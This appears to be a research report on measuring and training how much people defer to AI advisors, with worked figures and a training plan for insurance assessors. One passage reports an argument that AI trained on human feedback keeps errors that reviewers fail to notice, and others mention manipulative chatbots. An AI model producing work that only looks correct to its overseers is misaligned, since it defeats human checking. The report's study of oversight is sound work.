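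People's confidence is no better a guide to whether they defer the right amount. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to help people check the work of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. One design listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, though a supervisor who relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have judged the design a success.

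Trust ratings can still help explain behaviour, for example by showing that someone rejects advice they believe is good, but they can't replace a count of who was right.

### Separating two kinds of loss

The two ratios and d′ don't show how many correct answers each kind of mistake costs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure that does. They compare the person's actual score with three others:

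- The baseline is the score from always using whichever source is better overall.
- The benchmark is the best possible score from choosing between the two answers case by case, given the information available.
- The restricted benchmark is the best possible score for someone who switches exactly as often as this person does.

The gap between the benchmark and the restricted benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted benchmark and the actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong cases.

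The benchmark depends on what the person could have known. With perfect hindsight, they could have picked the right answer in all 320 disagreements and been right in 985 cases. A more realistic benchmark might assume they knew only the type of each case. Suppose 30 of the disagreements concern an unusual type on which the person is right 20 times and the advisor 10. The best policy would be to keep their own answer on those 30 and follow the advisor on the rest, which would make them right in 960 cases.

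| | Perfect hindsight | Knowing only the type of case |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: always following the advisor | 950 | 950 |
| Benchmark | 985 | 960 |
| Restricted benchmark, with 104 switches | 804 | 793 |
| Actual score | 790 | 790 |
| Reliance loss | 181 | 167 |
| Discrimination loss | 14 | 3 |

With either benchmark, nearly all of the loss comes from switching too rarely. Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the two sources could add. With perfect hindsight, that difference is 35 answers, so the reliance loss is 5.2 times the possible gain and the discrimination loss is 0.4 times the possible gain.

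A person can have a small discrimination loss without discriminating well. When the advisor is right in 89% of disagreements, almost any 104 cases are a fairly good set to switch on. Switching on 104 at random would give about 781 correct answers, only 23 fewer than the best choice. Someone who always followed the advisor would have no discrimination loss, because they would never choose between cases. A supervisor therefore needs d′ to judge the person's skill, as well as the loss figures to see whether that skill makes much difference.

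Guo and colleagues also use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" differently from most researchers. They say people over-rely if they follow the advisor more often than the best policy would, so accepting one wrong answer is not necessarily over-reliance. This is a better standard when nobody could have recognised the error. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an advisor's errors have no detectable pattern, the best policy is to always follow the more accurate source. Yet they call reliance appropriate only if the person and the advisor together do better than either alone. By that definition, always following the 95% advisor would not be appropriate reliance, because the person would only match the advisor's accuracy, even if no better policy existed.

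The framework changed the interpretation of three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a US law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations didn't improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had encouraged over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the lost accuracy came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would not have helped much.

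The hotel-review data led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The AI was so much better than people that always following it beat the results in every condition, and even perfect use of people's answers would have added little. That made the experiment a poor test of whether people and AI could do better together. Telling participants how accurate the AI was left them with a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of important words, although the reliance loss was similar. (The third experiment, on predicting rearrests, is relevant to whether asking for a first answer changes behaviour.)

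The method needs data on many cases to estimate the benchmark, and it applies only when the person must choose between two answers. For numerical estimates, weight of advice remains the natural measure. Unlike simple counts of right and wrong answers, the method can give more weight to serious mistakes by scoring answers in terms of money or harm.

### When the advisor is almost never wrong

The log above contains 50 wrong answers from the advisor. If the advisor were right 99.5% of the time, 1,000 cases would contain about five wrong answers. Relative self-reliance counts only errors on cases where the person's first answer was right, which leaves three or four. Getting 35 such cases, as in the first log, would take 10,000 cases in total.

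A few errors can't establish a catch rate, the share of an advisor's errors that a person notices. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule that if an event never happens in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The exact limit is somewhat lower when *n* is small. By that exact limit, a person who catches five errors out of five could still miss up to 45% in the long run. Showing that they miss fewer than 10% would take 29 catches in a row.

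d′ also can't be calculated when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual correction, which adds a half to the number of events and one to the number of trials. If a person accepts none of five wrong answers, their rate becomes 0.5/6, or about 8%, instead of zero. d′ can then be calculated, but with so few wrong answers, its value depends heavily on the correction.

The log can still measure the opposite mistake, which is rejecting correct advice. If the advisor is right 99.5% of the time and the person 70%, only the advisor would be right in about 298 of every 1,000 cases. A supervisor could measure fairly precisely how often the person rejected the advice in those cases. That may be enough for ordinary work, where catching every advisor error would add only three or four correct answers per 1,000 cases. The share of advisor errors the person catches becomes important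 when a single missed error could kill someone or ruin a company.

People's success at catching an older, weaker advisor's errors is poor evidence that they will catch a better system's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that errors become harder to detect as AI improves, because its answers become more convincing. The better system may also no longer make the obvious mistakes that people used to catch.

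### Planting errors on purpose

If the advisor makes too few mistakes, a supervisor can insert some. Peh and colleagues do this in a commercial test their institute is developing to measure how well people work with AI. In one type of task, candidates check an AI-written draft. The testers first told the AI to include a falsehood, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trick. They now use a program to insert errors after the AI has finished.

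They also place true but surprising statements beside the errors and mark candidates down for changing the true statements. Otherwise, someone who distrusted everything would get a perfect score.

Planted errors produce enough data quickly, but they change how common errors are, and therefore how suspicious people ought to be. Peh and colleagues give a formula for this, which can be simplified to:

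strength of evidence needed = (share of answers right / share wrong) × (cost of a needless correction / cost of a missed error)

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely a warning sign is when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Suppose missing an error is 20 times as bad as changing a correct answer. With a 99.5% accurate advisor, the person needs evidence of strength 199/20, or about 10, before rejecting an answer. If a drill uses planted errors to raise the error rate to 10%, the threshold falls to 9/20, or 0.45, so the person should reject an answer even when the evidence slightly supports it. Someone who used that threshold in real work would change many correct answers.

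People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, a tendency known as the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) discusses this effect among people who label images for training AI. When abnormal blood cells are rare, labellers say "no" more often and overlook more of them. Having several people check the same image may not solve the problem, since they have all become used to the same low rate. Someone who catches 90% of errors in a drill where one answer in ten is wrong may catch far fewer at work if errors are rarer there.

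Planting fewer errors reduces this distortion but takes longer. If an advisor is right 99.5% of the time, planting one error in every 100 cases would still triple its error rate, from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and collecting 30 planted errors would take 3,000 cases.

Planted errors are also hard to make realistic. In Peh and colleagues' simulations, the AI corrected every planted error in all 15 runs when it could see the source document. A system that good is unlikely to make such errors itself. Failing a drill is therefore more informative than passing one, because someone who misses simple planted errors will probably miss subtle real ones, which even people who pass may miss.

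### When the correct answer is late or unknown

Some judgments can be checked later, such as a forecast after the event or a diagnosis after a biopsy. When the advice is about a plan, for example, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest checking days or weeks later whether people achieved their goals. The supervisor has to record people's answers when they give them and set the date of the check in advance, because people may otherwise misremember what they first thought.

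Judging deference by delayed outcomes has three problems. As with bail decisions, the outcome may be visible for only one of the options, so the log can't be used to check whether some rejected advice was right. An outcome can also be good or bad by luck, whatever the quality of the advice, which matters more for a single life decision than for hundreds of similar cases. Finally, the organisation may have replaced the advisor by the time the results arrive.

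When a computer can check the answers, as with formal proofs or fully solved chess endgames, researchers don't have to wait to learn whether the advisor was right. They can also test people on real errors instead of artificial ones. A researcher could run an advisor that is right 99.5% of the time on 40,000 checkable problems, collect its mistakes, about 200 of them, and mix some into the cases that people see. Using many of them would still make errors unnaturally frequent. The main doubt is whether someone who can spot a superhuman system's errors in endgames can also spot them in medicine or law, where no such check exists.

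When answers can't be checked directly, an organisation might use a panel of experts or a stronger AI system as the reference. That reference must be more accurate than the advisor. Suppose a panel is right on 98% of yes-or-no cases, the advisor is right on 99.5%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they would disagree about 25 times, and in about 20 of those the panel's error would be counted as the advisor's. A person who made the same mistakes as the panel would then get credit for catching advisor errors that didn't exist.

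The problem is worse if the advisor's errors are ones that people tend to miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do research on AI safety. Developers train these systems partly on human feedback, which rewards work that looks correct to human reviewers, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that reviewers don't notice. A human panel would mark such work as correct and leave the errors out of the log.

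A stronger AI system may be a better reference. If it is right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent of the advisor's, it would disagree with the advisor in about six of 1,000 cases and be right in five of those. That is few enough for experts to investigate thoroughly. But if the two systems share training data or methods, they may also make the same mistakes, which would never appear as disagreements.

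Several AI systems together can catch more errors than the best one alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked a range of AI systems to find them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, and pooling every system's complaints would presumably produce more of them. It is also unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

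For a clearly superhuman advisor, the most practical approach is probably to use a stronger or independent system to find suspicious cases, have experts investigate only those, and add drills to find people who have stopped checking. This would give a reasonable estimate of how often people reject good advice and a much rougher one of how often they catch bad advice.

### Whether asking for a first answer changes the result

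All of these measures except final accuracy depend on a first answer, and asking for one may change how people use the advice. People seem to resist advice more once they have a view to defend, as the chess and chatbot experiments suggested. Keeping a log might therefore make a person look more stubborn than they usually are, or actually make them more stubborn.

Fogliato and colleagues asked some participants to predict whether an offender would be rearrested, then showed them an algorithm's prediction. Other participants saw the algorithm's prediction from the start. The two groups were about equally accurate. When Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment, they found that those who predicted first followed the algorithm at closer to the best rate but were slightly worse at choosing which of its predictions to accept.

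So a first answer isn't necessarily harmful. But the algorithm was right in only about two thirds of the cases that Berger and colleagues used from this experiment, so resisting it did little harm. Resisting a far better advisor to the same degree could do much more harm.

First answers can also change over time. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients before and after seeing an AI's advice. They noticed that advice on earlier patients could influence people's first estimates for later ones. After months of use, a person's first answer may no longer show how they would have judged the case had they never used the advisor. If they have learned from it, they will disagree with it less often, and some of the remaining disagreements may involve cases they understand unusually well. They may also have absorbed some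 of the advisor's mistakes, and a log of disagreements will omit those cases because their first answers match the advice.

A supervisor can check for the immediate effect of asking for a first answer by asking in a random fifth of cases and comparing final accuracy between those cases and the rest. In a log of 1,000 cases, the difference would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so the comparison would reveal only a large effect. Asking in only a fifth of cases also saves time, but it leaves about 64 disagreements instead of 320.

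Conversations with chatbots are harder to fit into the procedure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person may consult a chatbot many times while still forming a view, accept one part of an answer and reject another, or adopt its description of the problem without following its recommendation. They suggest tracking how much of the chatbot's wording remains in the finished work, how its influence changes during a conversation, and how often people check its sources. These measures can show that someone relies heavily on a chatbot or rarely checks it, but to judge whether they rely on it too much, a supervisor also has to know how often it was right and what the person would have done without it.

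## Training people and arranging work for calibrated deference

People who reject too much good advice need different help from people who accept too much bad advice, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. The person in the log was right 70% of the time, and their advisor was right 95% of the time. That person would gain far more by accepting advice more often than by getting better at choosing when to override it.

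### Getting people to accept more good advice

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23 standard deviations). Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best (0.55). The researchers recommend testing two cheap ways to do this, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Both would probably make a poor algorithm more popular too, so an organisation should use them only after checking that the algorithm is better.

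Showing people the advisor's track record ties their trust to its accuracy, but it made some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants less willing to use a better model and didn't stop Zonca and colleagues' participants from discounting advice. A count of past disagreements might work better, such as "when you and the advisor disagreed, it was right 57 times out of 64". People considering an override need to know how often the advisor is right when they disagree with it, and the count shows this along with both sides' errors. This is an inference from the failure of other formats, though, and the same double standard could make this one fail too.

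Letting people adjust the advice has better support. In three studies published in 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and a model's. People chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better. This was true even when they could make only very small changes.

A tight limit also reduces the harm from bad adjustments. Suppose the site manager from the earlier example can change the model's estimate by up to 2 days, and the model is typically off by 5 days. If the manager's changes are unrelated to the model's errors, the adjusted estimate is typically off by at most 5.4 days. Even if every change is in the wrong direction, it is typically off by at most 7. The manager alone is typically off by 20 days, so the company gets much better estimates if being allowed to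 make small changes persuades the manager to use the model.

Adjusting estimates doesn't teach the manager which ones need changing. The limit also rules out the rare large correction that would be justified, for example if the builders go on strike. A company that sets a limit therefore needs a separate procedure for such "broken leg" cases.

### An advisor that sometimes stays silent

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are more likely to accept advice from an AI that sometimes abstains. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to get. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then switch.

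One group got no AI advice on two of the middle decisions. These participants had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but the researchers picked those two decisions at random. The other group always got advice. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial expertise highest, acceptance was 53% with the selective AI and 38% with the constant one. Among everyone else it was 68% and 73%, which was not a statistically significant difference. How expert people felt predicted how they responded, but their actual accuracy didn't.

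The selective AI's silences seem to have kept self-rated experts from accepting its advice less over time. When their first answer was wrong, experts with the constant AI accepted its advice 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later. With the selective AI, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. The researchers attribute the difference to lower mental effort, because experts with the selective AI found the advice less tiring to deal with. But they estimate that lower effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance.

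Another possible reason is that the constant AI gave some pointless advice. On two of the middle decisions, it recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that experts who faced more disagreement became less receptive, but the comparison still favours silence over advice that was often useless.

The AI was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether silence also makes people accept more bad advice. Silence also deprives people of useful advice. Suppose the person in the log had an advisor that was silent on a random quarter of cases, and this made them accept its opposing advice 40% more often (roughly the increase among the self-rated experts), whether it was correct or wrong. They would be right on 82.6% of cases with advice and 70% without it, or 79.4% overall. With constant advice they were right on 79.0%, so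 the lost advice cancels nearly all the benefit. An advisor should therefore stay silent where its advice would help least, which requires a way to identify those cases.

### Making people think first

The most common remedy for over-reliance is to interrupt people before they can accept an answer automatically. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to do this: making people wait for the AI's suggestion, showing it only on request, and asking people for their own answer first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people disliked them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective methods were often the most frustrating to use.

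Later results are less consistent. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to predict from university students' grades and background whether they would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, while the others had to make their own prediction first.

Answering first increased over-reliance. People's odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction rose by nearly 60%. Their overall agreement with the AI also rose slightly, though that result was less certain. The researchers suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to a second opinion. The increase in over-reliance is the opposite of what one would expect from the chess experiment, where players stuck to the answers they had written down. Since the AI was wrong about only four students,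 the increase may depend on something unusual about those cases.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites another case in which three methods of this kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The methods worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

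A pause gives people time to check an answer but no new information, so it can help with puzzles they could solve if they tried. But when the advisor knows far more than they do, extra thought may only give them more reasons to keep a wrong answer.

### Warning people about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labelled each sample and was right five times out of six, but it always mislabelled one kind of sample, in which the cells were split 60 to 40 between the two colours.

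The table gives the average share of samples that participants got wrong. The third column covers the kind of sample the AI always got wrong, and the fourth covers the same kind with the colours reversed, which the AI always got right. The last column covers the same kind as the third, after the researchers switched the AI off. The figures for the second experiment are averages across groups of nearly equal size.

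| Experiment | What people read about the AI | AI wrong | AI right | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI help | 4% | 13% | 6% |

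In the first two experiments, warned participants copied fewer of the AI's errors without rejecting noticeably more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But in the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. The wording may also matter, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant.

Knowing the AI's error rate was not enough to stop people from copying its errors. In the first experiment, the people who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than either informed group's estimate, yet they copied the most errors.

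Some participants kept making the AI's mistake when they no longer had its help. In the third experiment, those who had used the AI without a warning made significantly more of these errors than those who had never used it. Those who had read the warning did not make significantly more errors than those who had never used the AI, but they didn't clearly differ from the unwarned group either. Warned participants also still applied the AI's bias to new samples with equal numbers of each colour.

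The task was easy, so participants could look at the sample again and see that the AI was wrong. Warning people about a much better advisor is riskier. If a warning makes the person in the log reject an extra tenth of all opposing advice, they lose about eight correct answers for every error they avoid.

### Teaching people where the advisor fails

Teaching people an advisor's weak points could in principle help them tell its good advice from its bad. People often fail to identify these weak points on their own. In an early study by Mozannar and colleagues, only half the participants could accurately describe the cases on which an AI did badly, even after practising on examples.

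In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore automated the process. A program looked for groups of similar cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. People then studied the descriptions and practised on examples.

In the first test, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. The AI and the people, each working alone, were right about 79% of the time. When people had the AI's help, those who hadn't taken the lessons were right 77.2% of the time, and those who had were right 82.6% of the time. Always following the AI would have given only about 79%, so the lessons probably helped people choose between its answers and their own. Some of the gain could also have come from practice at spotting blurred traffic lights.

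The second test was closer to the case of a clearly superior advisor. People answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 73% of the time, compared with 53% for people alone. With its help, people were right 75.0% of the time without lessons and 74.4% with them. The model's explanations sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer, so people may have learned from them most of what they would have learned from the lessons. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its particular weaknesses are only of historical interest.

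Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed with the language model. They found that its errors formed patterns, but the program described them poorly. They then gave 20 people the original lessons and asked them, before and after, whether they would trust the model with each of 20 questions. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

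But everyone saw the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group without the lessons. People also misapplied the lessons. On questions about moral scenarios, the share who correctly judged whether to trust the model fell from 64% to 12%. Even someone who knows that the model will probably fail may not be able to answer the question themselves.

That last problem is serious when the advisor is far better. Stringham and colleagues considered a type of question worth teaching if the model got at least a third of those questions wrong. But a model that gets two thirds of them right is still a better guide for someone who gets half right. A useful lesson has to identify cases where people do better than the advisor, and these become rarer as the advisor improves.

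The likely gains also shrink as the advisor improves. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5 was this weak, which together accounted for 38% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, they found only one, which accounted for 11%. If one skill also accounted for 11% of a 95% accurate advisor's errors, a lesson that helped people avoid all of those errors would raise accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

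### Correcting inflated self-assessment

A tutorial can also teach people about their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing*, some participants answered four practice questions, then saw the correct answers and explanations of their mistakes. Afterwards they estimated their scores more accurately, and the average error among those who had misjudged themselves fell from 1.7 to 1.1 questions out of six.

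The tutorial's effect on their use of advice is harder to interpret. People who had overrated themselves accepted correct opposing advice more often (36%, up from 24%) and kept more of their own correct answers. But overall accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made this group overconfident, or put them off the AI by showing them one of its mistakes.

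Chance could explain part of both changes. Someone who gets lucky on the first six questions is more likely to be classed as underrating themselves, and is also likely to do worse on the next six, with or without a tutorial. The reverse is true of someone unlucky. Comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids this problem, and accuracy did not differ significantly between those two groups. The tutorial may still help people who clearly overrate themselves, but the experiment gives little reason to offer it to everyone.

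### Explanations that people can check

Explanations are commonly used to help people tell good advice from bad, but they often make people accept more of both, as they did with the tutors who judged praise for students. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it.

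If a program says that a contract allows early termination and quotes the clause, a reader can confirm this in a minute instead of reading eighty pages. If the program only lists the factors that influenced its decision, the reader still has to judge whether it weighed them correctly, which may be as hard as solving the original problem. Sources help only if people check them, and the doctors who accepted wrong answers with citations may not have checked.

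In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and found that explanations had opposing effects. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduced how many correct answers people gave up for wrong advice. But they also made the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who saw it that way gave up more correct answers. The explanations had no comparable effect on how often people accepted useful corrections. The researchers measured these impressions rather than controlling them, so it is less certain that they caused the behaviour.

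User satisfaction is a poor way to choose between explanations. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared empty explanations of recommended chess moves (only that the move was the most advantageous) with informative ones (that it attacked the king and a rook at once). They concluded that most explanations make users more satisfied, whatever their quality.

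### A training plan for a team with a much better advisor

Suppose an insurer employs eight assessors who decide whether policies cover claims. They are right 70% of the time, compared with 95% for new software. The plan below therefore focuses on getting the assessors to accept more of the software's advice. The table shows how much support each step has.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Baseline test | Tested as a way to measure deference; its value for training is inferred |
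| Short lesson on exceptions | Tested; helped when people and AI were equally good, but not when the AI was much better |
| Feedback on overrides | Partly tested; feedback combined with payment helped people solving puzzles |
| Written reasons for overriding | Inferred |
| Practice without the software | Inferred |
| Retesting after updates | Inferred from differences between models |

In the baseline test, each assessor decides 200 old claims whose correct outcome is known, then sees the software's answer and decides again. The claims should be different for each assessor and new to the software. An assessor will disagree with the software about 65 times and be right about 8 of those times. An assessor who accepts advice at the same rates as the person in the log will override the software about 44 times, and about 6 of those overrides will be right.

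The insurer then searches all 1,600 claims for types that the assessors judge more accurately than the software. Suppose 160 of them include handwritten repair notes, and on these the assessors are right 80% of the time and the software 65%. Searching many types of claim will turn up some differences by chance, so the insurer should confirm this one on new claims before teaching it. If it holds, the insurer can teach assessors to decide claims with handwritten notes themselves, and otherwise to accept the software's answer unless they have information the software lacks. Following this rule would make the team right about 96.5% of the time, compared with 95% for the software alone and 79% for the team now.

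The insurer should choose the examples for the lesson, rather than the software's vendor. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) warns that someone could use fabricated examples to teach workers to rely on a system they shouldn't trust.

Each month, assessors see the claims on which they overrode the software and how many of those overrides were right. A record of 6 correct overrides out of 44 is hard to dismiss as bad luck. A colleague should also investigate a random sample of rejected claims, because the insurer may never find out that a rejected claim was valid unless the customer complains.

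Before overriding the software, an assessor writes one sentence naming a fact the software didn't have or noting that the claim is an agreed exception. A supervisor can compare the sentence with the list of information the software uses. This would catch mistakes like the one made by the official who wanted to override the bail algorithm because of a fact the algorithm had already counted.

Having to write a reason also makes overriding more work, which will discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. That is a reasonable trade for this team, but a team that accepted too many of the software's errors should instead write reasons for accepting advice. If wrongly rejecting a claim could do serious harm, for example by delaying urgent surgery, an assessor who doubts the software should be able to send the claim to a colleague without giving a reason.

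Assessors also decide 20 old claims a month without the software and then see the correct answers. They need their own skill for the exceptions and for days when the software is down, and the colonoscopy study raised the possibility that such skill fades. Practice may also reveal mistakes they have learned from the software, as some of Vicente and Matute's participants learned mistakes from the AI. The practice uses old claims because deciding 100 live claims without the software would produce about 25 extra errors. A year of practice is enough to estimate each assessor's accuracy to within about six percentage points.

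When the vendor updates the software, the insurer runs the new version on stored claims that the vendor has never seen. If the new version is right on 90% of claims with handwritten notes, the insurer should drop the exception for them, because assessors would lower the team's overall accuracy by about one percentage point if they kept deciding these claims themselves. The assessors should then take a shortened baseline test, since the new version's errors may be harder to notice.

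The experiments on silent advisors, warnings and answering first lasted only about 15 minutes each, so they can't show whether new habits survive months of ordinary work. The insurer can find out by starting four randomly chosen assessors on the plan three months before the others, then comparing the two groups on new claims. With so few people the comparison would be rough, but a gain close to the possible 16 points should be visible. Testing the first four again a few months after their monthly feedback stops would show whether they still accept good advice.
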